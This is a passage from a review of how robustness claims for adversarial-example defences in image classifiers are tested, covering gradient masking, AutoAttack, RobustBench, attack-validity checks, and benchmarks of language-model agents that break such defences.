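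*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that putting a small denoising network in front of a classifier produced models with 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD, even though other attacks could break them completely. The denoising network contains no rounding or other operations without a gradient, so checking the code for them would not have revealed the problem.

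### Why it keeps happening

The people who design a defence usually run the first attacks on it. They have less reason to keep improving an attack when it fails than when it succeeds, because failure looks like the result they hoped for. This can inflate robustness figures even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, if ten variants of a defence are equally weak but the attack happens to fail against one of them, the designers will naturally develop that one.

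Tramèr and colleagues found that in many adaptive tests, researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking what would have to change for the new one. They partly blame earlier re-tests, including their own, which reported only the final successful attack and not how it was developed.

Some of the mistakes are small and technical. One detector's evaluation used a custom version of PGD that left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. This attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and 32% with the margin loss, though success rates for the two losses normally differ by only a few points. Without the sign, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient, which for cross-entropy can be tiny when the network is confident.

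Asymmetrical adversarial training shows how a careful test can still fail. The defence trains one detector per class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to survive, because its designers had kept it simple and had tried a sensible adaptive attack. That attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes:

L(x′, y) = max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′)

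Suppose the true class scores 3 and its best rival 1. If the attack raises both scores by 5, the loss grows from 1 to 6, but the defence still picks the true class by the same margin. A perfect optimiser could maximise this loss without causing a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues ran the replacement once for each wrong class, raising that class's score relative to all the others.

These errors come from a habit of treating an upper bound as the true value. Readers who do this will see a fall from 55% to 37% as damage to the defence, even though the network has not changed.

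### Are the counts failure rates?

Defences failed in ten of ten, seven of nine and thirteen of thirteen re-tests. These counts may overstate the chance that a new defence will fail, because people who re-test defences may pick the ones that look suspicious.

This is largely wrong for the two earlier studies, because Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every eligible paper from one conference. But Athalye and colleagues had only nine papers. If these were a random sample of the defences of the time, seven failures out of nine would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

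This objection applies more strongly to the 2020 study. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from papers that a conference had accepted and that each illustrated a distinct idea, and they reported every defence they selected, whatever the result. But if they expected two defences to fail for the same reason, they kept only one, and they chose k-Winners-Take-All because it contradicted the accepted view of masking. Because they selected defences to cover many kinds, their results are a poor basis for estimating how often defences fail.

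Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, give some idea of what the counts leave out. They found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence against adversarial examples, but put the number of peer-reviewed defences broken by later work at just over thirty. They also mention dozens of variants of adversarial training, most of which a re-tester would skip because they pose no new problem for an attacker. Including these variants would lower the failure rate. Including unpublished re-tests might lower it too, since a failed attempt to break a defence is hard to publish.

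*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that reviewers suspect defence papers of inadequate testing even without evidence, while the security community examines new attacks much less strictly. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a successful attack is easier to check than a claim of robustness. The criticism is fairer when applied to whether an attack is feasible outside the laboratory, since a successful example on CIFAR-10 does not establish this.

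The counts are therefore poor estimates of a general failure rate, but they are good evidence that designers' reports that their own attacks had failed were a very weak sign of robustness, even after adaptive tests had become normal. A new defence that resembles adversarial training and claims a gain of one or two points deserves a different prior from one that claims a gain of 20 points by some other mechanism.

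### AutoAttack and RobustBench

One response was to take the choice of attack out of the designers' hands. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at several wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within the budget.
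- Square Attack, which needs only the network's scores.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The suite prevents the common mistakes of using too few steps, choosing a bad step size and relying on a single loss. Square Attack can also expose gradient masking that defeats the other three.

The default settings still balance attack strength against the computation required. Auto-PGD uses 100 steps and one start. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) also tests its own defence with 200 steps and ten restarts. It reports that black-box attacks did better than AutoAttack against two rival defences, CAAA and SODEF, which it takes as a sign of masking. Researchers who propose a competing method have an interest in such a finding, but the check is reasonable.

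RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and others started in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimisation loop for each image. These exclusions roughly match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. They make the ranking more reliable but narrower, because it leaves out the kinds of defence most likely to seem more robust than they are under a fixed test.

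Outside those limits, a score under AutoAttack can be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues exposed one such score with an adaptive attack they designed for *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Tramèr and colleagues had already warned that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they tested. AutoAttack can show that a defence has failed, but an unusual defence that scores well under it still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

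### Checking that the attack works

Some tests check the attack instead of the defence. The simplest removes the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Any classifier should fail if the change is large enough, so an attack that still does not succeed must be faulty.

The paper that proposed the error-correcting-code ensemble reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every picture grey, so no ten-class classifier can do better than 10%. The paper took the falling accuracy in the same graph as evidence against masking, but accuracy should have fallen to 10% or lower. A similar check uses human judgement. The paper on another of the thirteen defences claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels to any value, but earlier work had found that changing 25 is enough to alter the digit that people see.

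Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If this finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack found none, the attack is not working. If random search also finds none, the attack may still not be working, because adversarial examples can be far too rare to find this way.

In 2022, Roland Zimmermann and others proposed a more demanding check. The tester keeps most of the defended network but replaces its last layer with a new one, trained so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the perturbation budget around each test image. The tester then runs the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the altered network. If it fails to find an adversarial example, the attack is inadequate. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken the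 defences passed it. The attack originally used to evaluate *Ensemble everything everywhere* later failed the same test.

Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones, and the new last layer may remove the part of the network that caused the masking. Defences with detectors or other unusual components also need their own version of the test. Still, the test would have stopped most of those thirteen evaluations before publication, and researchers can run it without knowing how to break the defence.

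### From one budget to a curve

AutoAttack measures only how many images a model still classifies correctly under attack at a chosen perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that the choice of budget is arbitrary, that the result does not show how much a better attack would lower it, and that a tester cannot trade accuracy for less computation.

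Some present tests use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes a mistake. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found for image x, the measured robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. For example, if the sizes for five images are 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12, accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and 20% at 10. One run therefore gives a whole curve of accuracy against budget, and each point on it is an upper bound because the attack may have missed a smaller change.

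Different attacks find the smallest change on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore keep the best result for each image across a large pool of attacks and call the resulting curve the attack frontier. They score a single attack, or a group of attacks, by how close its curve comes to that frontier:

index = (R − A) / (R − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the frontier, and R is what the area would be if no attack ever succeeded, measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If R is 18, A* is 7 and A is 7.11, the index is (18 − 7.11)/(18 − 7), or 99%.

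Running the whole pool takes too long for everyday use, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller groups of attacks with a greedy procedure. It adds whichever attack or extra steps improve the average index most per forward or backward pass. The groups use at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack. They chose the groups using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. For pixel-wise changes, the largest group matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. For changes limited by their overall length, it did so on 12, and the smallest group did just as well.

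The improvement for pixel-wise attacks is small. AutoAttack's index on the 13 networks was between 98.3% and 99.7%, while the largest group scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. The comparison also slightly favours the new method, because the groups come from the same pool that defines the frontier, and Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from a limited number of budgets. The small improvement is mildly reassuring for RobustBench, since a large collection of other attacks found little that AutoAttack had missed on these networks.

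The rankings were less stable. As the budget changed, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under pixel-wise attacks, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five under length-limited attacks. A claim that one defence is more robust than another may therefore hold only near the budget tested.

The frontier cannot replace an adaptive attack. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, and nearly all the networks had been trained in ways that leave gradients usable. Against a defence that masks gradients, every attack in the pool could fail, and an index of 100% would mean only that no attack in the pool had done better.

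### Automated attackers

If designers are poor judges of their own defences, an AI system that could read the code and devise an attack would be a useful independent tester. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how close language models are to doing this. Carlini and colleagues found 211 distinct defences with public code and got 46 of them to run. These 46 supplied 51 implementations, and another 24 came from a self-study course in which known defences had been rewritten to be easy to read.

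For each defence, the language model receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the usual limits on perturbation size. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. Carlini and colleagues built an agent that takes a language model through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, apply FGSM, and extend this to an iterated attack.

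| Language model | Course exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 | 6 of 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 | 11 of 51 |

(One caption gives 9 of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the text and the table of results both give 6.)

The gap between the columns suggests that much of the difficulty comes from working with ordinary research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 implementations to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and produced working FGSM attacks on 13 and working iterated attacks on 11.

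The models had a more fundamental weakness at the last stage. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, they could take steps along the gradient but never worked out how to repair it. They could run a standard attack on unfamiliar code but could not adapt it to the defence. Carlini and colleagues also found that showing the models a published attack on the same defence did not significantly help.

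These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer systems can do. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model.

### What has held up

Multi-step adversarial training has withstood these attacks. It was the main defence that remained effective in 2018, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust in a review of the field. Nobody has proved that the measured accuracy of these networks under attack is close to the true figure, but it has fallen by only a few points after years of attempts by many people using many methods.

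Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 has also improved, from 47% in 2018 to 73.7% under AutoAttack by 2024. Brian Bartoldson and others reached the higher figure with much larger networks and a great deal of generated training data. In the same year, Sajjad Amini and others raised it to 75.3% by suppressing small variations in the signals inside an adversarially trained network. Their best ImageNet result was 62.1%, up from 59.6%. RobustBench uses a budget of only 4 for ImageNet, so neither figure can be compared with the original ImageNet claims for logit pairing, which allowed changes of up to 16.

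A perfect score may be impossible. Bartoldson and others estimated that people would label only about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because some permitted changes alter what a 32-by-32-pixel picture seems to show. Adversarial training also has lasting drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority* lists poor scaling to large models, lower accuracy on unaltered images, and robustness that does not carry over to other threat models. In an extreme case of the last problem, Dai and colleagues' adversarially trained network had almost no protection against geometric distortions.

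Certified methods avoid the cycle of claims and re-tests, because a later attack cannot overturn a correct proof. However, their guarantees are much weaker than the best measured results. In 2021, Bohang Zhang and others certified 40.1% of CIFAR-10 test images against pixel-wise changes of up to 8/255, using a network designed for the purpose. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others used randomised smoothing to certify 71% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of length 0.5. This is higher than the 62.1% for adversarial training, but it covers much shorter changes. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 picture by 4/255 makes a change of length 6.1, about twelve times the certified length.
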